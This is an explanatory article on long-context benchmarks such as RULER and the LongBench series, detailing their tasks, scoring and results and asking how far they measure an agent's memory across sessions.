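# Long-context benchmarks such as RULER and LongBench: what they measure and what they leave out for multi-session memory

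## Context windows, sessions and agent memory

A long-context benchmark tests how well a language model answers questions that depend on one long text. Two of the best known are RULER, which uses computer-generated texts, and the LongBench series, which draws on real documents. The model receives the whole text with each question and carries nothing over to the next item.

Many language models now also work as agents. Software runs the model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a calendar or a code editor, and returns it to the same user or project day after day. The agent needs information from earlier sessions, which the software keeps in a memory outside the model.

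People came to treat long-context scores as evidence about agent memory because both involve using information that arrived long before the question. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 covers both under one heading, "Memory and long-context". But a benchmark puts the text in the model's context, while an agent must have saved the information before anyone asked for it. How much can we infer from a model's RULER or LongBench score about an agent that runs on that model for weeks, in separate sessions, while facts change and engineers replace parts of the system?

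### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word such as "cat"; longer words break into several. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. A common rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in for one request. It must hold everything the model considers: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, tool output and the question itself. The answer often counts against the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list 1,048,576 tokens for input and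 output together for Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or around seven novels, according to a conversion that the software developer Simon Willison noted when Google announced its first window of that size in February 2024. His posts, collected in *20 posts tagged "long-context"*, also show how the windows grew. Gemini 1.0 Pro took 30,720 tokens of input, and Claude 2.1, in late 2023, took 200,000. By March 2024 Google was giving some developers early access to Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1,048,576, the same number it lists for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same month Meta claimed ten million for Llama 4 Scout. Anthropic opened a million-token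 window to its larger customers in August 2025, at a higher price for long requests, and dropped the surcharge for two of its models in March 2026. The advertised maximum at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has therefore been near a million for some time, and much of the recent change has been in who can use the full window and at what price.

The context window's size also depends on the product. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two models for which the surcharge on a million tokens was removed, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for the same model in subscribers' chats.

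### What is left after a session

A session is one continuous interaction with an agent, after which the software clears the context window. The model retains nothing from the session because its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot appears to remember what someone typed five minutes ago because the software resends the earlier turns with each new message. When the session ends, the software stops sending them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, therefore call the window temporary working context and "not durable state".

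One remedy would be to resend the full history from the first session onward. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulates assistants whose sessions average between about 1,700 and 2,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, a million-token window would hold around 400 such sessions. A coding agent that reads whole files and long error logs fills the same window much sooner.

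Goyal and Ray object that replaying a history on every turn becomes slow, expensive and eventually impossible. Their point about expense is now somewhat weaker. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a request that fills the window costs about $10 for input alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens for the successor model, and $0.20 per million for text that the service can reread from a cache. Caching doesn't raise the length limit, so a history that keeps growing will still reach it.

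Some users also found that answers got worse well before the window was full. Willison quotes a Hacker News commenter who coined the phrase "context rot" for this decline in June 2025. The commenter's workaround, a manual form of agent memory, was to have the model summarise the conversation at intervals and then paste the summary into a new session. Similarly, Anthropic says that Fable 5 doesn't lose track of a long task even when the work runs to millions of tokens, and that notes it has written for itself help it do better. A one-million-token window cannot hold that much at once, so notes or summaries presumably accounted for part of the performance that the heading credits to memory and long context together.

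### The four steps of agent memory

Agent memory is information kept outside the model between sessions, together with the procedures that write, store and retrieve it. Zhu and colleagues describe the route from an old session to a new answer as a pipeline of writing, storage, retrieval and use.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant for a soup recipe in March and mentions that she is allergic to shellfish. In June she asks the same assistant to book a dinner for Friday.

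The first step, writing, happens in March, when a model reads the conversation and creates a record of it. The model may record that the user is allergic to shellfish. It may instead record that she prefers meals without seafood, which is vaguer and no longer sounds dangerous, or it may save only the recipe. The system must choose what to preserve before it receives the questions that would show what matters, a difficulty Zhu and colleagues call the write-before-query barrier. Goyal and Ray call the model that creates the memory the writer, and the model that later answers from it the reader. One model can fill both roles.

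The result then goes into a store, which can take several forms. Goyal and Ray compare four:

- the complete transcript, which the reader goes through in full each time;
- the transcript cut into chunks, from which a search picks a few for each question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG);
- notes in ordinary language, which a model writes under a size limit;
- a knowledge graph with a fixed schema, meaning a set of short claims in a prescribed form, such as "user – allergy – shellfish".

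The first two preserve the original wording, but the writer of a note chooses what to leave out. A fixed schema holds only the kinds of fact its designers foresaw, so an assistant whose schema has no field for allergies would lose the allergy however carefully the model read the conversation. A note written in March may also change later, because many systems condense their notes again as the history grows. Zhu and colleagues point out that each further rewrite can lose more.

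Retrieval takes place in June, when the request for a table on Friday doesn't mention allergies. A common search method converts the request and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Thirty notes about earlier restaurant bookings may well be closer than one remark about soup. Some systems avoid this problem by putting the entire memory in the context window at the start of each session, which works as long as the memory stays small.

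Use is what the reader does with the material it receives. The allergy note is now in the window, probably among many others, and the reader has to apply it to the choice of restaurant. It could still miss the note or attribute the allergy to the wrong person.

This last step most resembles a long-context benchmark, because the evidence is in the window and the model has to find it and apply it. A high score is therefore relevant to an agent's memory, but most directly to this one step of the four. The user cannot tell which step failed, because she ends up with a table at an oyster bar whether the writer dropped her allergy, the search missed it or the reader ignored it. But each failure needs a different fix, because a stronger reader cannot recover a fact that was never written down.

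The boundaries between the steps are somewhat blurred. If the stored note records only a preference, the failure can be attributed to the writer for losing detail or to the reader for not checking with the user before booking. Zhu and colleagues present their diagnoses as a guide to which step to repair, and do not claim that every memory system allows only one way to attribute a failure.

### Dependencies between sessions

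The June booking is an example of a cross-session dependency, where the right answer or action in one session depends on what happened in an earlier one. Here, one remark from one earlier session is enough. Other dependencies are harder, and the timelines that Zhu and colleagues generate contain several kinds, which the same story can illustrate.

Later sessions can replace earlier facts. If the woman reports in May that a doctor has ruled out the allergy, the correct behaviour in June depends on both sessions and their order. An agent that still avoids shellfish gives a stale answer, meaning one based on a value that has since been replaced. Zhu and colleagues mention much the same case, a planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. A user might also ask what the value was before the change, or how often it has changed. The agent needs the history of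 updates to answer, and a store that overwrites old values no longer has it.

Similar facts also accumulate. Over the spring the woman may have mentioned her brother's nut allergy and a colleague's dislike of fish. The information about her own allergy is still there and unchanged, but more passages now resemble it. Text that resembles the needed evidence but doesn't answer the question is called a distractor.

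Some requests require information from several sessions. To book a dinner with the user's manager, the agent may need one session in which she named her manager and another in which she said that this person is vegetarian. To count the client dinners she has had since March, the agent must find every relevant session, and missing one makes the count wrong.

A long document can also contain corrections, similar names and facts that a reader must combine. In a cross-session dependency, however, the software clears the context window between the fact and the question, so the agent has only what it saved. If a tester puts all the sessions in one prompt, in order, the facts stay the same, but the test no longer measures how well the agent saves and retrieves them.

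### Memory operations and lifecycle events

So far, only the agent's memory has changed between March and June, but in practice engineers change the agent too. A memory operation is an ordinary action on stored content, such as writing, updating, merging or deleting a fact. A lifecycle event is a change to a running agent or its memory system, such as replacing the model or migrating the store to a new database.

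"Lifecycle" has more than one meaning in writing on agent memory. It can mean the history of a single stored fact, which memory operations create, revise and delete. Zhu and colleagues use the word for the whole time an agent is deployed, including the gradual loss of detail in its notes, but they use "lifecycle event" only for actions taken on the agent.

Their formula for how memory develops makes the distinction fairly exact:

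$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory before session $t$ is written into it, $H_t$ is the dialogue of that session, and $U$ is the procedure that produces the updated memory $M_{t+1}$. The settings of $U$, written $\theta$, are the model that does the writing, its prompts and, in some systems, a word limit. Memory operations happen when $U$ runs, and they change the content from session to session while $U$ and $\theta$ stay the same. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a lifecycle event changes $\theta$ by replacing the model at a chosen session. Other lifecycle events alter $M$ from outside without changing $\theta$, as when an administrator wipes part of the store.

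Compaction, the condensing of stored text to save space, can be a memory operation or a lifecycle event. It is a memory operation when the agent shortens its notes after every session as part of its normal procedure, and a lifecycle event when an engineer decides to recompact everything the agent has accumulated, even though the resulting text might look much the same. Zhu and colleagues mean the second kind when they list compaction with model updates and prompt revisions as routine operational events. A test can therefore include thousands of memory operations and no lifecycle events.

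Lifecycle events are hard to avoid over a long deployment. Goyal and Ray observe that a useful store may build up over months or years, while teams replace the models that use it much sooner, for reasons including cost, speed, safety and the retirement of older versions. Rebuilding the memory each time can be expensive, and the original conversations may no longer exist, so the new model often uses the old store. In the dinner example, the assistant that books the table in June may run on a different model from the one that wrote the note in March. If the new model misreads that note, the database still returns results and no error appears.

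## How RULER generates and scores its tests

A model that answers from stored notes has to pick the right note out of everything else in its context window. The simplest test of this ability is needle-in-a-haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published on GitHub in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, the haystack. Kamradt hid a remark about San Francisco in essays by Paul Graham. The model receives the whole text and then a question that only the hidden sentence answers. The tester repeats this with different haystack lengths and needle depths.

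AI companies often quoted results of this kind when they announced long-context models, but soon almost every model passed. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) tested 17 models this way, and 16 of them scored above 93% with 32K (about 32,000) tokens of text. At 128K, GPT-4, Yi-34B and the much smaller LWM all scored 100%, so the test could not rank them. On RULER's wider set of tasks, the same three models scored 81.2%, 77.3% and 65.0% at that length.

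The original test is easy partly because the question repeats the needle's wording, so a model can find the answer by matching words. The dinner request and the allergy note shared no such words.

### The thirteen tasks

RULER generates test items at whatever length and difficulty the tester sets. Each item includes a text that contains the evidence, along with the correct answer. Most of the content is random, which keeps a model from answering from what it learned in training. Hsieh and colleagues first tried 18 settings on eight open models, then kept 13 after dropping those whose scores rose and fell with the scores on others. They also chose tasks that most models handle well at 4K tokens, because they wanted to see whether a model performs as well when the input grows.

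The table gives a short made-up sample of each type.

| Task | Sample | Correct answer | What grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | (essay text) One of the special magic numbers for quiet-harbour is: 4718203. (essay text) What is the number for quiet-harbour? | 4718203 | The surrounding text |
| Multi-key | The same, with further numbers for brave-kettle, slow-comet and pale-orchard | 4718203 | The essays, or the number of other needles |
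| Multi-value | Four different numbers for quiet-harbour, far apart. What are all of them? | All four numbers | The essays |
| Multi-query | One number each for four keys. What are the numbers for all four? | All four numbers | The essays |
| Variable tracking | VAR A = 52917 (filler) VAR B = A (filler) VAR C = B. Which variables have the value 52917? | A, B, C | The filler |
| Common words | 1. plum 2. desk 3. plum 4. moth 5. desk 6. rain. Which two words are most common? | plum, desk | The number of uncommon words |
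| Frequent words | vok .... trel vok .... sund vok trel. Which two coded words appear most? | vok, trel | The total number of words |
| Single-hop questions | Document 1: a passage on tea. Document 2: a passage on the Loire. Where does the Loire end? | The Atlantic | The number of irrelevant passages |
| Multi-hop questions | Document 4: Ada Brandt directed the film. Document 31: Brandt grew up in Graz. Where did the film's director grow up? | Graz | The number of irrelevant passages |

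Eight of RULER's 13 tasks test retrieval. Three of them hide a single item, called a needle, in filler text. The needle is a seven-digit number among repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, a seven-digit number among Paul Graham's essays, or a 32-digit identifier among the essays. Three multi-key tasks add distractors. The mildest hides four needles in the essays and asks the model for the number in one of them. In the other two, the surrounding text consists entirely of other needles, so a longer input contains more distractors, much as an agent's memory does when it grows.

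The multi-value and multi-query tasks each require a complete list of four answers. In the multi-value task, all four numbers under one key count as correct because later numbers don't replace earlier ones.

Variable tracking is a stand-in for following references to the same person or thing through a text. The program assigns a number to one variable, sets four more variables each equal to the one before, and scatters the five statements through the filler. The model has to return the names of all five variables. RULER can add chains or links, but each variable is assigned only once, so the model never has to work out which of two assignments is current.

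Hsieh and colleagues call the common-words and frequent-words tasks aggregation and present them as proxies for summarisation. In both tasks, the evidence is spread over much of the input. For the common-words task, the program generates a numbered list in which ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear three times each. The ten common words always take up 300 entries, which is a tenth of a 3,000-entry list but only a hundredth of a 30,000-entry list.

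The frequent-words task behaves differently as it grows. The program draws invented words from a Zeta distribution, in which a few words are very frequent and most are rare. In a text of $N$ words, the word with rank $k$ appears about

$$\frac{k^{-\alpha}N}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

times, where $\zeta$ is the Zeta function and $\alpha$ controls how steeply the frequencies fall. RULER sets $\alpha$ to 2 and uses meaningless dots for the top rank, so the correct answers are the words ranked second, third and fourth. They make up about 15.2%, 6.8% and 3.8% of the text, and the next word makes up 2.4%. These shares stay the same at every length. A model that looked closely at only part of a long text could still get the answer right, whereas in the common-words task the ten target words become ever harder to spot.

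For the two question-answering tasks, Hsieh and colleagues took existing sets of questions about short passages and surrounded the passages containing the answers with random ones from the same set. Each SQuAD question can be answered from one passage, while each HotpotQA question needs two. These are the only tasks with ordinary questions about ordinary prose, and the ones where a model might already know the answer.

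Most of the prompts tell the model what to look for before the text begins. The needle tasks open with a notice that the text will contain special magic numbers and that a quiz about them will follow. The common-words task opens with an instruction to memorise the words that appear most often. The model gets the key it must look up only at the end, but unlike the writer of an agent's memory, it is told from the start what kind of information matters.

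### From answers to an effective context length

Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths: 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens, for a total of 39,000 prompts per model. Each prompt ends with the opening words of an answer, so that the model completes the sentence instead of refusing or explaining. A scoring program then calculates recall, the share of expected strings that appear in the output. A model that finds four of five expected variables gets 80% for that item, and listing wrong names alongside the right ones doesn't lower the score.

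The score at each length is the plain average of the 13 tasks, eight of which test retrieval. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, scored 78.9% on retrieval at 128K, 59.2% on variable tracking, 39.8% on the two aggregation tasks and 47.6% on question answering. Its overall score was 66.6%, but it would have been about 56% if the four categories had counted equally.

Hsieh and colleagues condense a model's six scores into an effective context length, the longest tested input on which the model scores above 85.6%. That threshold is the score of Llama2-7B, a small model with a 4K window, on 4K inputs. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5, 95.8, 95.4, 94.8, 88.4 and 66.6 on inputs from 4K to 128K. It passes at 64K and fails at 128K, so its effective length is 64K, half of the 128K that Meta claims.

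Hsieh and colleagues also rank the models by two weighted averages, one for users who mostly send long inputs and one for users who mostly send short ones. The published figures correspond to weights that rise from 1 to 6, or fall from 6 to 1, across the six lengths. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average that favours long inputs is

$$\frac{1(96.5)+2(95.8)+3(95.4)+4(94.8)+5(88.4)+6(66.6)}{21}=85.5$$

With the weights reversed, the average is 93.7. The model ranks fourth of the 17 by the first average and third by the second. Both sets of weights are guesses about how long people's inputs are. The first average counts a 128K input six times as much as a 4K input, although it is 32 times as long. Weights proportional to length would give an average of 78.9.

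The threshold is fairly arbitrary. Hsieh and colleagues treat a score above it as satisfactory, but they don't name any use for which 85.6% would be good enough. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, they use a lower threshold of 79.4%, the score of the base version of Llama2-7B. If they had applied that threshold to the 17 main models, 12 of them would have had a different effective length. GPT-4's would have risen from 64K to 128K, and that of Gradient's extended version of Llama 3 70B from 16K to 64K. Gradient's model scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the actual threshold, and could easily pass with a new sample of questions.

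A model can also pass overall while doing poorly in one category. GLM4, a nine-billion-parameter model, passes at 64K with 86.7%, though it scored only 58.3% on aggregation at that length. Hsieh and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each category, again from Llama2-7B at 4K. By these thresholds, Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 8K for aggregation, 64K for retrieval and variable tracking, and 128K for question answering, compared with 32K overall. The question-answering threshold is only 49.7%, which makes the 128K figure less impressive. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from the scores by category and length than from the overall effective length.

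### What the 2024 tests found

All 17 models had claimed windows of at least 32K tokens, and ten of them scored above the threshold at 32K. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128K. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test it at the million tokens Google claimed for it, and every other model fell below the threshold at or before its claimed length. A selection shows how differently the scores declined:

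| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Yi-34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
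| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

LWM scores below the threshold even at the shortest length, so it has no effective length. But at 128K it scores higher than Qwen2, which scored higher than GPT-4 at 4K. Training on longer texts didn't always improve results. Hsieh and colleagues compared versions of LWM with different training lengths, and at 256K the version with a training length of a million tokens scored lower than the one with 512K.

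RULER examines the errors of Yi-34B most closely, at lengths of up to 256K. In the standard needle test, the model was nearly perfect when the needle paired a word with a number, but with 32-digit identifiers it sometimes returned only part of the string. Distractors lowered its score more, by about 40 points at 256K when other needles filled the entire haystack. In that test it often returned a value located close to the right one, so it seemed to find the right region of the text but not the right line. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. When several values belonged to the same key, Yi often repeated some and left out others.

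Yi also copied from its prompt when inputs were long. The common-words prompt begins with one solved example, and at 128K more than 80% of Yi's answers repeated a string from that example. It never did this on short inputs. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the example, Yi copied the beginning of the list instead. LWM and another open model, LongAlpaca, copied as well. On the same task, Mistral-7B sometimes answered with words that are common in English generally, such as "the" and "a", without counting the words in the list.

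Yi's question-answering scores fell towards its scores with no passages at all as the number of irrelevant passages grew. Some of its wrong answers were the same ones it gave without any text. A failure like this would be hard to notice in an agent, because an answer can sound reasonable even when it isn't based on the stored notes. But these observations are about open models from 2024, and some of the weaknesses have since become much rarer.

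### Scores of 2025 and 2026 models

RULER now separates the leading models very little at lengths up to 128K. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 series, at six lengths from 10K to 320K tokens. Its scores stayed between 92.9% and 95.4%, with no downward trend. Sandlund used only five questions per task, or 65 per length, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is fewer than two questions. Over the same lengths, the model fell from 72% to 48% on OOLONG-synth, a newer benchmark that requires counting and comparing many items. Sandlund describes RULER as "largely saturated for frontier models", and GPT-5.4's decline on OOLONG-synth suggests that long inputs still cause it problems that RULER doesn't detect.

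Open models have caught up too. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, reports a score of 97.0% at 128K, above Gemini 1.5 Pro's leading score of 94.4% in 2024. The model combines the standard Transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries forward a compact summary of earlier text. When Hsieh and colleagues tested a small pure Mamba model, it did worse than Llama2-7B even on inputs of 4K or less. At 256K, Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B are less than a tenth of a point apart, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, scores only 52.3%. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 95% at a million tokens, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*.

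The question-answering tasks are largely why the strongest models tend to score a few points below 100. *Merlin* (2026), which evaluates a tool for removing duplicate text from prompts, includes GPT-5.1's scores on unaltered 8K inputs. The model scored 100% on the hardest multi-key task, which consists entirely of identifiers, but 76% on the HotpotQA questions, with 50 items in each. A model that scored 76% on both question-answering tasks and made no other mistakes would average 96.3%. Length can't explain most of that loss, since Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 18% of these questions even at 4K. *Merlin* calls RULER one of the most discriminating public tests of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on its hardest retrieval task.

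RULER still reveals large differences among smaller models and unfinished ones. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that its developers trained further for Indian languages. One version scored 96.6% at 8K, 82.4% at 32K and 46.9% at 128K, though these averages apparently exclude the question-answering tasks. A developer who saw only the 8K score would not know that the model lost more than half of the evidence in long inputs. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) compared 16 mostly small models and could still rank them at 32K. EngGPT2-16B-A3B scored higher than four other Italian models but lower than Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024.

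At shorter lengths, much of the difference between small models may come from question answering. *Double-P* (2026), a paper on processing long inputs faster, reports average scores at 16K of 94.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 91.3% for Qwen3-8B (2025). Both models score at or near 100% on most of the retrieval tasks, and the two question-answering tasks account for about 2.8 of the 3.3 points between their averages.

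A model can score high on RULER without a long context window. Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to work through a document in pieces, either by reading one slice at a time or by passing part of the job to a fresh copy of itself. No copy could hold more than 8K tokens. The system scored 100% on the retrieval tasks at every length and 85.8% overall at 320K. Its effective context length would therefore be at least 320K under the rule of Hsieh and colleagues, which is 40 times what any copy could hold. Its score on the common-words task fell from 100% at 10K to 18% at 320K, because the copies lost information when they merged their counts and the ten words became rarer as the text grew. It still scored 93% on the frequent-words task, where each word's share of the text doesn't change with length.

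This is encouraging for agents with small context windows, which also have to work from pieces of a long record. But each copy of Sandlund's model received its instructions before reading its slice of the input, so it knew what to extract, whereas a model writing notes for later sessions doesn't know what those sessions will need.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that RULER gives one score per length, without breaking results down by where the evidence appears in the text. Averaging over positions can hide models' tendency, found in earlier research, to overlook information in the middle of a long input. The original needle test could reveal this tendency because it varied the needle's depth. Good results at 4K are also of limited significance, because Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models could do at that length. They mention that harder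 settings lead to much lower scores on short inputs, but they don't include those results.

The RULER paper reports only preliminary testing of how prompt wording affects scores, and later experience suggests that the effect can be large. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers used RULER at 128K to monitor its training. The model scored close to zero on question answering but normally on retrieval and aggregation, because it continued the question-answering prompt with more questions in the same style, and the scoring program marked every such reply as wrong. For a model that would otherwise get two thirds of these questions right, this would cut the overall average by about ten points. The developers chose not to add RULER-style prompts to the training data, because that would have improved the score without improving the underlying ability.

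Models that reason before they answer need a different procedure. *LoongRL* (2025), a paper on training such models, removed the opening words of the answer from their prompts because the models tended to start reasoning instead of completing the sentence. It allowed them up to 8,192 tokens of output and scored only what came after the reasoning. Other models kept the original prompt. Two RULER scores in the same table may therefore come from different tests, and the same model can get different scores in different papers. Hsieh and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B at 91.6% for 16K, three points below the figure in *Double-P*, and most of the gap comes from the aggregation tasks. The cause could be the random draw of examples, the prompts or the exact version of the model. Differences of two or three points between papers are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

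Hsieh and colleagues also could not show that their artificial tasks predict performance on real ones. They designed variable tracking to resemble following a character through a text, and word counting to resemble summarising, but they had too few realistic long tasks with easily checked answers to test whether the scores correlate. They recommend RULER as a convenient check of a model's behaviour but advise against preferring it to more realistic tests such as NoCha, which tests models on claims about whole novels.

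## How the LongBench series collects realistic questions

Realistic tests of the kind Hsieh and colleagues recommend take more work to build than RULER, because people have to find long texts and write questions that have one clear answer. A group at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had started on this before RULER came out. Their benchmark, *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), has 4,750 test items in English and Chinese. *LongBench v2* (2024) has 503 much harder questions about longer texts, and *LongBench Pro* (2026), from a different group, has 1,500 items at six set lengths.

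### The first LongBench and LongBench-E

The English items in the first LongBench average 6,711 words, or about 9,000 tokens, and the Chinese items average 13,386 characters. Nine thousand tokens was a lot in 2023, when one of the eight models in the original tests, a version of Llama2-7B, could take in only 4,000.

The items come from 21 datasets. Bai and colleagues took six from earlier research as they were, adapted ten and made five themselves. The datasets fall into six categories:

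- questions about one document, such as a story, a research paper or a government report;
- questions that need evidence from several documents, mixed with irrelevant ones;
- summaries of reports, news articles and meetings;
- few-shot learning, where the long text is a set of solved examples (up to 600 in one dataset) and the model handles one more case;
- artificial tasks, such as counting the different passages in a shuffled set full of repeats;
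- code completion, where the model writes the next line of a program.

Some of these texts are less natural than described. For HotpotQA (which RULER also uses) and two similar datasets, Bai and colleagues added irrelevant Wikipedia articles until the text reached the target length.

Fourteen of the 21 datasets use word overlap for scoring. Eight of them use F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

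$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "Graz" and the model writes "He grew up in Graz", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/5, so a correct answer scores 33%. The other six use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. "The council rejected the plan" scores 80% against "The council approved the plan". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not reflect answer quality and may underrate models that write at length. The best of their eight models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, scored 44.7 overall, which is not the percentage of items it got right.

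Bai and colleagues also asked some of the questions without the text, to see how much the models already knew. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 31.7 without the text and 51.6 with it, while Llama2-7B scored 25.5 without it and 25.4 with it. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, a common source of training data, so both models had probably seen the facts before. On the new English questions that Bai and colleagues wrote, GPT-3.5 scored 15.7 without the text and 52.3 with it.

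In another experiment, which fairly closely resembled the writing step of agent memory, a model summarised each chunk of a long text and then worked from the summaries alone. GPT-3.5's average on the four summarisation datasets fell from 23.9 to 18.0. On QMSum, where each item concerns a particular matter in a meeting, it fell from 23.4 to 16.6. Only on the Chinese meeting transcripts, the longest of the four, did results improve after compression. The scores measure word overlap, which is a crude measure of such a loss, but all three models showed the same pattern.

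LongBench-E is a second version of LongBench for studying the effect of length. In the main version, one dataset of news articles averages about 2,100 words and one of stories and film scripts about 18,400, so comparing short items with long ones largely means comparing different tasks. For LongBench-E, Bai and colleagues drew similar numbers of items from three length ranges (up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and above 8,000) across 13 of the English datasets, so they could track a model's score on the same tasks as the texts grew. GPT-3.5's score fell by 17% from the shortest range to the longest. The score of ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a small model whose training included longer texts, fell by only 4%, although its overall score on the main version was lower than GPT-3.5's.

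Leading models now handle texts of this length easily, but developers still use the first LongBench to check whether a technical change has made a model worse. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SKT, gives scores of 62.80 before and 62.99 after a change that limits how much earlier text the model uses for each new token.

### How people wrote the questions for LongBench v2

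By late 2024, many models could find a stated fact in a long text, so Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) designed *LongBench v2* to require more than that. They also replaced word-overlap scoring with multiple choice. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so a program can mark it reliably and guessing yields 25%.

LongBench v2 recruited 97 annotators, most of them students in fields such as computer science, law and economics. Each annotator uploaded one or more documents that they had read or used themselves, and the software rejected anything shorter than 8,192 words or too similar to an earlier upload. For some tasks, the organisers supplied the material instead, such as vocabulary books for two rare languages. The annotator then wrote a question, four options, the correct answer and the evidence for it. The instructions ruled out questions that relied on counting large numbers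 of things, looking up a single fact or specialist knowledge, as well as questions made awkward just to defeat the reviewer.

Next, three fast models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried to answer each question. If all three were right, the question went back to its author as too easy. The others each went to one of 24 reviewers, whom the organisers had chosen from among the annotators. The reviewer downloaded the documents and could search them while answering. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back to its author. After 15 minutes the reviewer could give up and choose "I don't know the answer". The reviewer then saw the official answer with its evidence and judged whether that answer was right. An author could revise a question up to five times.

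LongBench v2 has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000 and an average of 104,000. In a final check of 70 questions, Bai and colleagues found two with faulty answers and three that someone could answer within 15 minutes by searching the web. The questions took more than two months of work and cost about 100,000 yuan.

Reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, got 57.7%. The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had 15 minutes, and reading a text of median length at 250 words a minute takes more than three and a half hours. Questions that the reviewers answered correctly and quickly had also been removed from the set. The sorting into easy and hard questions also used their results, which is why they scored 100% on the 192 easy questions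 and 25.1%, about the level of guessing, on the 311 hard ones. The human score is therefore best read as a result of how the questions were filtered.

Reasoning helped the models. GPT-4o scored 50.1% when it answered directly and 51.2% when prompted to think step by step, both well below o1-preview's score. The open models gained 3.4 points on average from the step-by-step prompt.

### What the two controls rule out

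A model could do well on such a test without reading the text if it remembered the documents from training or if the correct option looked the most plausible. Bai and colleagues therefore ran five models on the questions alone. GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the text and 50.1% with it, and GLM-4-Plus scored 27.6% and 44.3%. Prior knowledge and guessing therefore can't explain most of the two models' gains over the 25% expected by chance, though GPT-4o's 33.1% is too high to be luck. It answered 40% of the single-document questions correctly with no document, and some of those questions concern novels and papers it may have seen.

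The control is less reassuring for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.8% without the text and 30.0% with it, so its score is very little evidence that it used the text. Even a large gain doesn't show how much of the text a model used, because a question may depend on only two paragraphs of a novel.

The second control tests whether retrieving relevant passages can replace reading the full text. Bai and colleagues cut each text into chunks of 512 tokens, ranked the chunks by their similarity to the question and its four options, and gave the models between 4 and 256 of them. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 64 chunks, about 32,000 tokens, than with its full window of 128,000. GLM-4-Plus also did better with the smaller selection. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval, using all 256 chunks, was 0.6 points below its score without retrieval. Bai and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone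 cannot solve the questions.

The result does rule out the idea that a strong model needs only a handful of passages. But GPT-4o's best retrieval run used 256 chunks, which hold about 131,000 tokens, while the median text has only about 72,000. For more than half of the questions, that run must have contained the whole text in its original order, which helps explain why the two scores are nearly equal. The search could also use the four answer options, whereas an assistant searching its notes before booking a restaurant has no such options to direct it to a note about shellfish.

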